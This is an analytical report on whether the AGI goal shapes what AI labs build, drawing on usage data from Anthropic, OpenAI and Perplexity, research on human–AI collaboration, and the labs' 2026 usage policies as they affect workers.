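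A model can do well on this test without asking what a client meant or helping a colleague find a mistake. OpenAI's researchers also estimated how much time and money an expert might save by trying the model first and fixing or redoing its work when it fails. Like the delegation formula above, this estimates what supervising a model would save, but it does not test how people and models work together. That matters because CheXpert, the tool that read scans better than most radiologists, would have passed a test of this kind but did not help the radiologists who used it.

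Labs would have practical reasons to favour automated tests of a model alone even if nobody wanted AGI. To test a person and a model together, researchers need many participants, who differ in skill and learn as they go. The study of support workers using a GPT-based assistant covered thousands of people. A lab that releases several models a year cannot run a trial like that for each one, but it can repeat an automated test overnight.

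Some influential tests also come from people who worry about AI's progress. METR measures time horizons partly because it wants early warning of systems that could improve themselves, and Kinniment and colleagues chose their newest tests for their relevance to AI research. The results still attract a lot of attention. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole tech world seems to be waiting for the next update to METR's graph. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's measure alongside CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. Models' success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

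This rise doesn't show that labs trained for the test, because models improved on almost everything in the same period. Better evidence would be a model that improves more on the skills a popular test covers than on similar skills that no test covers. Labs could also run a simple experiment by publishing a score for how well people perform when working with each new model. If companies began to compete on that score, researchers could see whether models became better assistants as a result.

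### AlphaFold and narrow systems

Critics who want AI without AGI often point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold cannot write an email or answer a customer, but by 2022 DeepMind had published its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

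Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has some sympathy with this view. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer and done more things like AlphaFold. But he sees AGI as compatible with such work. Digital Watch's *Competing visions of AGI emerge at Google DeepMind and Microsoft* reports that he views it as a scientific tool for problems such as fusion energy and new materials. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence, so AlphaFold came from a lab that already had the AGI goal. The goal evidently doesn't prevent a lab from building narrow systems, at least when a large parent company funds it.

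Other companies have mostly not built such systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, whereas industry dominates general-purpose AI. Weather and climate are an exception, where companies lead development of the large models. The pursuit of revenue would produce this general pattern, and so would the AGI goal. DeepMind's free database of protein predictions earns nothing directly, while a general-purpose model can serve customers in thousands of trades for one training cost.

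Narrow systems are not necessarily good for the workers who use them, either. AlphaFold automates much of a task that structural biologists train for years to do, and it helps many other biologists who could never have done that task themselves. In Acemoglu and colleagues' classification, this is partly expertise levelling, which they say has an ambiguous effect on workers. If the money spent on general-purpose models had gone into narrow ones, there might be more tools like AlphaFold and also more like the Aviation Maintenance Automator.

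### What workers want automated

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025), by a Stanford team that includes Brynjolfsson, compared what workers want with what companies build. The researchers asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much they would like AI to take over particular tasks in their jobs, 844 tasks in all, and asked 52 AI experts how well current agents could do them. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about losing their jobs or enjoying their work less. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

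The team then sorted the tasks by how much workers wanted them automated and how capable AI already was at them. They matched the tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in new technology companies, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers did not particularly want automated. The study also found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only about 1% of use of Claude's chat service in Anthropic's early data.

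The 41% may overstate the mismatch between what start-ups build and what workers want. Workers did not favour automating 54% of tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would probably have chosen unwanted ones more often than these companies did. The figure also counts every match between a company and a task equally, whether the company raised $500,000 or $500 million.

The AGI goal doesn't seem to be responsible for the remaining mismatch either. Most Y Combinator start-ups sell a particular product and aren't trying to build AGI, yet many automate tasks that workers would rather keep. They sell to employers, who may not want the same things as their staff, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to this difference. A defender of Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that the AGI goal still matters, because start-ups build on the labs' models and so depend on what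 the labs have made those models good at.

Workers in the study also rated how much involvement they want to keep, on a five-point scale from none to full control. In 45% of occupations, the most popular answer was the middle point, an equal partnership between the worker and the AI. Neither GDPval nor METR's time horizon measures how well a model works as an equal partner. These answers reflect workers' experience with AI in early 2025, and they might answer differently now that agents can do much more.

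### Labs with different aims

Labs that describe the AGI goal differently sell some of the same products, though they would be expected to sell different ones if the goal determined what they build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell a coding agent and software that carries out office work, even though Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman wants limited systems under human oversight and Google's Demis Hassabis wants a tool for science. The Daily AI Digest reports that Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a capable personal agent, and Meta has published model weights that anyone can download. The other four do this less, or not at all, with their best models.

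The differences between them mostly come from what the companies already sold. Microsoft puts its assistant into Word and Excel. Google has search, a cloud business and DeepMind's scientific work. Meta earns its money from adverts on social networks, so it has less need to charge for a model. Thinking Machines Lab, whose stated aim comes closest to augmentation, launched its first product in October 2025: Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt open-weight models. It may build tools for other workers later, but a new company needs customers soon, and developers are the easiest to find.

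None of these companies has rejected AGI, so they make a poor comparison group. Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own language models, is a better comparison because its founders have distanced it from the pursuit of AGI. In 2025 it launched North, a product whose agents search a company's documents and carry out office tasks. So a lab that sells to businesses and doesn't pursue AGI has built much the same kind of product as labs that do. But one company isn't enough to show that the goal makes no difference, and bigger labs largely shape the methods and customer expectations in Cohere's field. If AGI labs made agents popular, Cohere might be following them without sharing their aim.

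### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

If Claude Code's sales stopped growing, Anthropic's response would help show whether the AGI goal changes what it builds. A lab guided by revenue would move engineers to whatever sold better, while a lab guided by AGI would keep improving its coding agents because its own researchers need them. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, against almost 150% in the second, so something like this test may come soon. The test would be imperfect, since a lab guided by revenue might also keep improving its agents if it expected faster research to raise revenue later.

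Information about training would help more. Labs know how much computing power and how many practice tasks they devote to each kind of work. If health care customers brought in 15% of a lab's revenue but health care got 2% of its training tasks, revenue alone would not easily explain the gap. The lab might answer that good practice tasks are harder to make in medicine, which an outsider could check by asking what companies charge to make them. OpenAI already says labs should have to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. Those reports could also break down training by occupation, though rivals would find that information useful too.

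A lab's rejected project proposals would be the most direct evidence, because they show how the people deciding saw *N*. A regulator or court could obtain them, and a journalist might be able to.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI says this fits reports of researchers finding other uses for the chips, and those uses were still AI training and experiments. A week is too short to plan a new product, so the episode is weak evidence of what labs would do if they gave up AGI for good. It does suggest that slowing the pursuit of AGI would not by itself move engineers and chips to tools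 for mechanics or nurses, and that someone would also have to make those tools worth building.

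## How far the product decides how work is shared

A lab can sell the same model both as a chat window and as an agent. If people hand over more work to the agent, then whoever designs the products helps decide how people and AI share the work. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on the use of Claude, published since early 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index.

### How the index sorts conversations

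For the index, Claude sorts a large sample of conversations into five patterns. Anthropic counts two as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user asks for corrections. The three augmentation patterns are "learning", "task iteration" and "validation" (the user asks for comments on their own work). In November 2025, about 3% of chat conversations fitted none of the five patterns.

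A small difference in how someone uses Claude can separate automation from augmentation. If a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic classifies this as a feedback loop, which counts as automation. If the user rewrites a few sentences before asking for another version, the conversation looks more like task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

The API data also don't link one request to the next, so each record is a single request and reply. A long exchange between a person and a company's support tool would appear as many separate records, and each might look like a simple handover. The API figures therefore probably overstate automation somewhat.

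| Sample | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Directive conversations in chat | Automation on the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | – | "Decreased sharply" |

The chat figures for August are calculated from the changes Anthropic reported for November, and the 77% comes from Anthropic's September 2025 report. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* gives the 53% for February. Anthropic's latest report, from June 2026, gives no new overall split, and in mid-November Anthropic's web page for the index still listed 26 June as its last update.

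The series is hard to interpret because both the classifier and the product changed. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the August conversations and Sonnet 4.5 for the November ones. It has found that changing the classifier usually makes a modest difference, but the swing back to augmentation was only five percentage points, so the new classifier could account for some of it. Anthropic also suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, led people to collaborate more.

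Anthropic reports that in its February API data, augmentation rose slightly while automation fell sharply, so many more records must have fitted neither category. PPC Land attributes the fall in automation to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code's many small requests made up a growing share of API traffic, and a single piece of a job may not look like either kind of use.

The automated share of chat conversations can also change because people move between products. Suppose 50 of 100 chat conversations are automated, and 20 of those 50 move to an agent. The automated share in chat falls from 50% to 37.5%, although people delegate as much as before. If collaborative conversations moved instead, the share would rise. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from chat to the API, so the chat data no longer show how people use Claude overall.

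Between January 2025 and February 2026, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete grew many times over by METR's measure, while augmentation's share of chat use fell only from 56% to 53%. This is evidence against the idea that capability alone decides how much work people hand over to AI.

### The same kind of work in chat and in Claude Code

Handing Claude a whole task counts as automation, however simple the task is. Anthropic's example is "Translate this paragraph into French", which leaves Claude very little to decide. Anthropic uses a separate autonomy score, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), to measure how much the user leaves Claude to decide. In November 2025, API use was much more automated than chat, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

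In June 2026 Anthropic used the autonomy scale to compare Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined. Cowork is another product in which Claude can work for hours on its own. Anthropic sorted conversations by their main output, such as an explanation, a report or a script. Claude Code sessions had higher autonomy for 26 of the 31 types of output. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets and 0.37 across all conversations.

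People might delegate more in Claude Code than in chat even when they want the same kind of output, or they might use it for outputs that always leave more to the AI. A made-up example shows how to separate the two explanations. Suppose 60% of chat conversations produce explanations, rated 2 for delegation, and 40% produce scripts, rated 3, for an average of 2.4. In Claude Code, 40% produce explanations, rated 2.4, and 60% produce scripts, rated 3.4, for an average of 3. Higher ratings for the same kinds of output account for 0.4 of the 0.6 gap, and the larger share of scripts accounts for the other 0.2. In Anthropic's data, too, about two thirds of the gap comes from more delegation on the same kinds of output and about one third from the mix of outputs.

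Blog posts and articles are the clearest case. People ask for similar things in Claude Code as in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

The model may explain part of the gap, because Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, the gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.26. Anthropic concluded that the product is "likely more important than the underlying model".

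That conclusion goes further than the numbers do. The Sonnet comparison shows that the model cannot explain the whole gap, but ranking the two influences also requires an estimate of what the model does. A rough one is possible. If the product adds 0.26 whichever model it runs on, and Opus adds *m* compared with the other models, then

0.37 = 0.26 + (0.54 − 0.10) × *m*,

so *m* is 0.25. On these assumptions, switching from Sonnet to Opus raises autonomy about as much as switching from chat to Claude Code. The product accounts for more of the average gap only because fewer than half of the sessions differ in their model. Users also tend to choose Opus for harder work, so some of the 0.25 may reflect the work and not the model.

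### Whether the product causes the difference

The most serious problem with the comparison is that users choose which product to open. Someone who has already planned an article may give the plan to Claude Code, while someone still working out what to say opens a chat. Comparing the same type of output on the same model doesn't remove this difference in intention.

People also differ in how much they like to delegate. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Deja and Sta. Maria (2026) built a website-management tool in which people could do each job themselves or ask an AI assistant to do it. Over sixteen scenarios, people did not systematically avoid delegating riskier operations. Differences between people accounted for about half the variance in delegation, far more than differences between tasks. If people who like to delegate are drawn to Claude Code, Anthropic would find a gap even if the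 product had no influence on anyone. Its own survey shows that who uses which product is not random. The share of women's sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than for men in similar occupations, and their automated share was 7.3 points lower.

The ratings also come from Claude. A Claude Code transcript contains long stretches of the AI reading files and running commands, which a rater may mistake for autonomy even when the user specified every step. When Anthropic introduced the scale, it checked the ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of chat transcripts, and it considers the measure directionally accurate but not exact. The contrast between 13 rounds and one prompt is more reliable, since it mostly depends on counting messages. But a count of messages can miss some of the user's work, since a single prompt can refer Claude to pages of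 notes and the user may spend an hour editing the result in another program.

Grouping Cowork with chat is a weakness that probably works against Anthropic's conclusion. Cowork is itself built for delegation, so including it likely makes the gap look smaller than a comparison with chat alone would.

The model is also hard to separate from the product. Claude Code can open the user's files and run programs, so a model that would have to ask for a missing document in a chat can find it itself. Someone who delegates more in Claude Code may do so because of what the model can do with those tools rather than because of the interface.

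### Why heavy delegators are optimistic

Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions from mid-May to early June. The survey asked how they expected AI to affect their pay, job security, chance of finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people at work over the next year. People with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic on all of these, and the association was strongest for pay and finding a job. People who delegated more were also more likely to feel that AI had made their skills more valuable, a view that 57% of respondents shared. 68% agreed that they learned more with AI, and this share barely changed with how much people delegated.

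These results are encouraging for anyone who worries that delegating to AI hurts the person who delegates, but enthusiasm for AI may explain them. People who already like AI are probably more willing to hand over whole tasks and more hopeful about the consequences. Anthropic acknowledges this and controlled for how long each person had used Claude, because it expected early adopters to be more enthusiastic. The estimates hardly changed. But in its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less and iterated more than newer users. If early adopters were more enthusiastic, and enthusiasts delegated more, the longer-standing users should have delegated more. So account age seems a poor measure of the enthusiasm that could explain the results.

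The survey also misses many of the people who might be pessimistic. Anthropic left out respondents with fewer than five sessions, so someone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude is unlikely to appear. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American jobs.

Respondents were mostly hopeful about themselves and much less so about junior staff. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. When a manager gives Claude work that used to go to a trainee, the manager may have good reason to expect higher pay and the trainee good reason to worry. There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have made up a smaller share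 of Anthropic's technical hiring. Over the same period the company's use of agents grew quickly, and by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. One AI company's hiring may not tell us much about other employers, but it shows why we can't judge whether delegation is good for workers from the optimism of the people who delegate.

### Data from OpenAI and Perplexity

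OpenAI's data resemble Anthropic's in several ways, including the selection problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, compared OpenAI's agent, Codex, with ChatGPT. In one week of June 2026, Codex used at least one outside tool in 60.3% of its turns, compared with 21.9% for ChatGPT. People mostly asked Codex to produce something, whereas in earlier research on ChatGPT nearly half of all prompts asked for information or advice.

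Johnston and colleagues found large differences in how people with access to the same model use agents. They argue that use would be similar if adoption depended only on what the model can do.

| Users | Share of users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of all text generated |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Staff of business customers | 17.3% | 63.3% |
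| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The last column overstates how common agents are, because an agent generates far more text than a chat does. Among engineers at customer companies, Codex produced 88.3% of all text, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's text.

Legal teams' use of Codex illustrates the employer's influence. Among the legal staff of OpenAI's customers, Codex produced 1.9% of the average person's text. Inside OpenAI, legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026, but its share in such teams reached about 20% by early April and around 75% within another month. OpenAI was then running training sessions and encouraging every department to adopt the agent. Other employers may not be able to repeat this, since OpenAI's staff also know the technology well and face no limits on use. Still, it suggests that an employer's decisions can matter as much as the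 product's design. Customers' legal teams may be starting to follow. According to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, their number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold since February, presumably from very few.

Capability seems to matter more once people are using an agent. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small sample of personal Codex accounts. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Better models, more practice and new features could all have contributed to the increase. Only a few months earlier, the split between automation and augmentation in Claude's chat service had hardly changed, so a chat window may limit how much of a new capability people use.

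*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison. It matches users of the AI company Perplexity's search product with users of its agent, Computer, whose opening requests were nearly identical. The search product worked on its own for 33 seconds per session and Computer for 26 minutes. Matching on the opening request accounts for differences in the task, but not for why one user chose Computer and another chose search. A search tool also cannot work for 26 minutes, even if its user wants it to. Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity and the data are the company's own, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

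### Experiments that come close

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) tested part of the question with a controlled experiment. They had 20 students solve programming problems with two tools, in random order. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot suggests code and answers questions while the programmer works. OpenHands is an agent that edits files and runs programs itself. All the students used Copilot regularly and none had used a coding agent, so they had not chosen the agent because they liked delegating.

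The students solved 25% of the problems with Copilot and 60% with the agent. When they succeeded, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. But Chen and colleagues counted the whole session for Copilot and left out the minutes when the agent was working. With those included, the agent took 27.9 minutes.

The same students divided the work differently depending on the tool, though with both they usually began by copying in the problem's instructions. With Copilot, they then installed the required software, ran the code and tested it themselves. With OpenHands, they mostly left these jobs to the agent and spent their effort checking what it had done. The model may explain part of the difference, because students could choose which one they used in Copilot, while OpenHands always ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, Chen and colleagues regarded the available models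 as about equally good.

Although the agent helped the students, 55% understood Copilot's output better, and many would still rather use Copilot in future. Understanding agents' output is a larger problem at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents.

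A change in a product's default setting can serve as a natural experiment because the company makes the choice, not the user. According to Cursor, when the programming tool made its agent the default mode, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared the results with a group that the change did not affect. LeadDev reports that companies with the agent as their default merged 39% more code changes, and that nearly two in three opening messages asked the agent to write code. This suggests that defaults matter, but the 39% measures output, not how programmers and the agent shared the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also looks at output, in a study of over 100,000 developers as they moved from autocomplete to more independent agents.

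Workplace trials are feasible too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised the agent on the chats it could handle and dealt with the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled every chat. Johnston and colleagues summarise a field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues gave office workers an AI assistant inside their email, meeting and writing software. The workers saved time, especially on email, but showed little sign of taking on different tasks. Both experiments compare having an AI system with having none, so they cannot show whether two products built on one model would lead people to share work differently.

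### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial seems to have held the model constant and assigned the product at random. A company could run a trial with office workers who have never used an agent, giving them all the same files and tools. Half, chosen at random, would get a product that stops after each step so the worker can decide what comes next, and the other half would get one that works until the task is finished. The company would separately randomize whether each worker's product ran on a newer model or an older, weaker one. The results would show the effects of the product and the model on the same scale, which the June comparison could not do.

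Raters who don't know which product a worker used would judge how many of the important decisions the worker made and check the finished work for errors. Asking the workers a week later to explain what they had produced and why could test how well they understood it.

The trial would not need to be very large. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × *σ*² ÷ *δ*² people, where *δ* is the smallest difference the trial should detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. Detecting a difference of 0.26 points, with an assumed *σ* of 1, would take about 240 workers with each product, or 480 in all, and the same 480 could also be used to compare the models. If each worker contributed 20 tasks and half the variance came from differences between people, as Dizon and colleagues found, about 125 workers with each product would be enough. Adding tasks beyond 20 would hardly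 help, because the remaining variation is mostly between people.

If the product made little difference in the trial, the gap in Anthropic's data would mostly reflect people choosing the tool that suits them. A lab that made its agent stop more often would then probably lose the customers who wanted to delegate, without changing how much work they handed over. If the difference were close to 0.26, the product's design would be changing how people work, including those who had no preference beforehand.

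To learn what this means for jobs, the researchers would have to assign whole teams instead of individuals and follow them for a year or more. They could then see whether teams with the agent hired fewer juniors, which users' scores would not show. That would take many more participants and an employer willing to have its teams' tools assigned at random.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude use, with access only to aggregate results. Those groups studied what users had already chosen to do, but a trial would require Anthropic to let researchers decide which product people use.

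## What usage policies and access limits can direct

A lab can also try to direct how its models are used by setting rules and cutting off customers who break them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Both companies forbid many uses and attach conditions to others, but neither forbids customers from using its models to replace workers.

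### What the labs forbid

Anthropic's rules bind everyone who sends input to its models, including through another company's product. If the online shop's support tool runs on Claude, the rules cover the software firm, the shop and the shop's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban weapons development, hacking, fraud, election interference and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. OpenAI also bans political campaigning and real-money gambling, and Anthropic bans erotic chat. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of this year's changes clarify older rules, partly because Claude now does longer and more independent work.

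A few of the bans protect workers. Neither lab lets an employer use its models to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic also forbids tracking people's location, biometrics or communications without their consent. Acemoglu and colleagues, who consider surveillance more harmful than automation, would presumably welcome this. But employees are unlikely to refuse a camera at home if they would lose their jobs for refusing.

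OpenAI forbids customers from using its models to help train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. It says this is for safety, because training on a model's output can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has a similar rule. Both labs therefore forbid a use because of its purpose, even when they can't tell the purpose from a single request. For example, someone who asks for 10,000 worked maths problems may be writing a textbook or training a rival model.

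### What they allow on conditions

Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Employment covers hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, performance reviews and dismissal. When a model recommends something about an individual in a high-risk area, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it "meaningfully" before anyone relies or acts on it. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

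OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions in a similar list of areas unless a human reviews them. It also requires companies whose tools give tailored legal or medical advice to involve a licensed professional. Its general terms prohibit users from basing employment decisions about a person on the model's output at all, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that allows such decisions after review.

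Anthropic exempts business operations that don't advise on or decide about a specific individual. The exemption matters a great deal for a company that is reducing its support team:

| What the employer does with Claude | What Anthropic requires |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a support job | Human review, and applicants are told |
| Recommends which 30 of 100 support workers to dismiss | Human review, and the workers are told |
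| Estimates how many support workers the company will need next year | Nothing specific |
| Answers the customers' chats instead of the workers | Customers are told that they are talking to AI |

Anthropic's conditions therefore protect a worker whom the model picks for dismissal. They do nothing for a worker whose job the model takes over.

Anthropic has both widened and narrowed these conditions. In 2025 they applied only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy update*. The current text has no such exception. However, the earlier list of high-risk uses included generating journalism and publishing it automatically, and the new list does not, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. That condition probably came closest to requiring a person in an ordinary production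 job.

### How the labs find and punish breaches

Anthropic monitors use of its models and may warn a customer, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Automatic safeguards also block or limit some answers as the model produces them. Users did not always know when this happened. In June the company promised to tell them when it blocks or limits an answer over national-security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

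Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. But it also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, so the totals don't show how many accounts it banned for forbidden uses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a better idea of what the company looks for. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and the copying of Claude's abilities into other models. Search Engine Journal describes one of these cases, in which a France-based advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 websites that posed as independent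 local news outlets. Anthropic banned the agency for the deception. Under the new policy, an agency that put its own name on the sites could probably let Claude write every article.

OpenAI also monitors use and lets users appeal penalties. Developers once had to wait for OpenAI to approve an application before releasing it to the public, and in 2021 OpenAI ruled out whole types of product, such as tweet generators. It dropped the waiting period in October 2022 and the requirement to register applications in November. It still requires approval for national-security uses and for companies that resell direct access to its models.

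Some conditions may do more to assign responsibility than to change what people do. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that when OpenAI introduced an earlier version of its rule on licensed advice in 2025, the company said it had not changed how its models behave. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, read the rule as an attempt to limit liability, since people could still ask ChatGPT for legal or medical advice.

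### Two uses that labs have restricted

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version on general release refuses advanced hacking requests, so OpenAI decides who can use the model for them.

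Anthropic does something similar with its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals can apply for looser safeguards. The lab often can't tell from the wording whether a request to find the weak point in a server's software comes from the server's owner or a thief, so it refuses many such requests by default and then checks who is asking.

A lab that restricts how its models are used can put its government business at risk, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows. Anthropic refused to remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. The designation could make federal buyers and defence contractors wary of using Claude.

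The direct cost was probably modest. In July 2025 the department had offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, while Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect cost, from contractors choosing another supplier, is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so it could evidently bear the loss, though it might otherwise have grown faster.

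The refusal denied the Pentagon one supplier, and other labs also sell to governments. OpenAI supports national-security uses that it has approved, as long as people keep control of decisions to use force and nobody uses its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic may itself agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate. A customer that dislikes one lab's limits can negotiate with the others, but they may have set some of the same limits.

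### Why neither lab forbids replacing workers

A support tool sends a lab the same request whether it will replace a worker or assist one. Managers decide about staff later, may have several reasons for their decision, and leave no record of it with the lab. A ban on replacing workers would also put a lot of Anthropic's income in doubt, because much of what businesses do through its API is automation.

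Requests for help with hacking or training rival models also resemble legitimate ones, so that similarity can't be the whole explanation. The main differences are the number of legitimate users and the seriousness of the harm. Few people need a model that can break into servers, and a single break-in can do enormous damage, so a lab loses little by refusing most such requests and checking the rest. But nearly every business has a legitimate use for software that answers customers, and dismissing staff is usually lawful.

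A lab could still ask its business customers about their plans, as OpenAI once asked developers about their applications. Spending two hours on each of the million or so businesses that use OpenAI's products would take two million hours, or about 1,000 reviewers working for a year. At $200,000 per reviewer, that would cost $200 million, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford. The bigger problem is that customers could tell the lab whatever it wanted to hear, or change their plans the following month.

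A complete ban on automating tasks would also be bad for many workers, because it would block the uses that workers in the Stanford team's survey welcomed. A ban on dismissing anyone whose tasks the AI had taken over would be closer to what critics want, but a lab would have to investigate the reasons for each dismissal, which even employment courts find difficult.

### Judging the effect on workers in advance

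Katya Klinova wrote *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* while at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. She wants to steer AI away from excessive automation but does not propose to ban automation, which she thinks can be harmless if new and better jobs replace the old ones and workers can get them. She also explains why even people who share her aim find it hard to act on.

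Much of the difficulty is in predicting how a technology will affect the demand for labour. A company that introduces AI may cut jobs while its suppliers and competitors add or lose them. If it passes its savings on to customers, they may spend the money elsewhere and create work there. The same application can also have opposite effects in different places. Self-driving technology may displace drivers on ordinary roads but let people work where conditions are too dangerous to drive. Early research is harder to judge because it can lead to products that displace workers or products that help them. Nobody knows what the same engineers would have built otherwise.

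Some technologies neither automate nor augment work. Klinova gives the example of self-service checkouts, which transfer the cashier's task to a customer who does it unpaid. A shop's chatbot can do the same if customers spend longer explaining a problem to it than they would have spent with a person, though a lab reading the transcripts would see a successful conversation.

Klinova also doubts how the companies describe their own products. Firms that sell workplace monitoring often say it helps workers. She argues that it weakens them, because an employer who can't see how hard people work has to motivate them with decent conditions and bonuses, while one who sees everything can set targets and punish those who miss them. She borrows a term from game theory and calls the claim that a product augments humans a "cheap signal". Any company can make that claim, whatever its product does, so buyers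 and regulators learn nothing from it.

She would make the signal harder to send. Companies would publish independent surveys of workers who use a system, and explain what say those workers had in introducing it and how they can challenge it. Governments could agree to buy AI only from companies that assess and disclose their effect on jobs. That would reward a lab for good evidence without requiring it to refuse any customers.

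The Partnership on AI later turned this approach into its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023). The guidelines include a tool for assessing an AI system's effect on jobs, which lists signs of benefit, such as new paid tasks, and signs of harm, such as the loss of a job's core tasks or a shift of work to lower-paid people. An organisation can use the list before it builds or buys a system, and the guidelines recommend involving the workers affected.

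Such a list suits a particular product better than a general-purpose model. Nearly every sign of benefit and harm would apply to some use of GPT-6 Astra. For a support tool at one company, someone could answer most of the questions in an afternoon with help from the support staff. The labs' own deployment companies are therefore in the best position to use the guidelines, since their engineers already know which workflow they are redesigning and who does it now. But signs of both kinds will often appear in the same project, and someone still has to decide which matter more, a question on which an employer and its workers may well disagree.

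### How long one lab's refusal would hold

If a lab refused customers who planned to replace staff, most could move to another lab within weeks. If every lab with a closed model refused them too, they could still run open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 were about four months behind the best closed ones.

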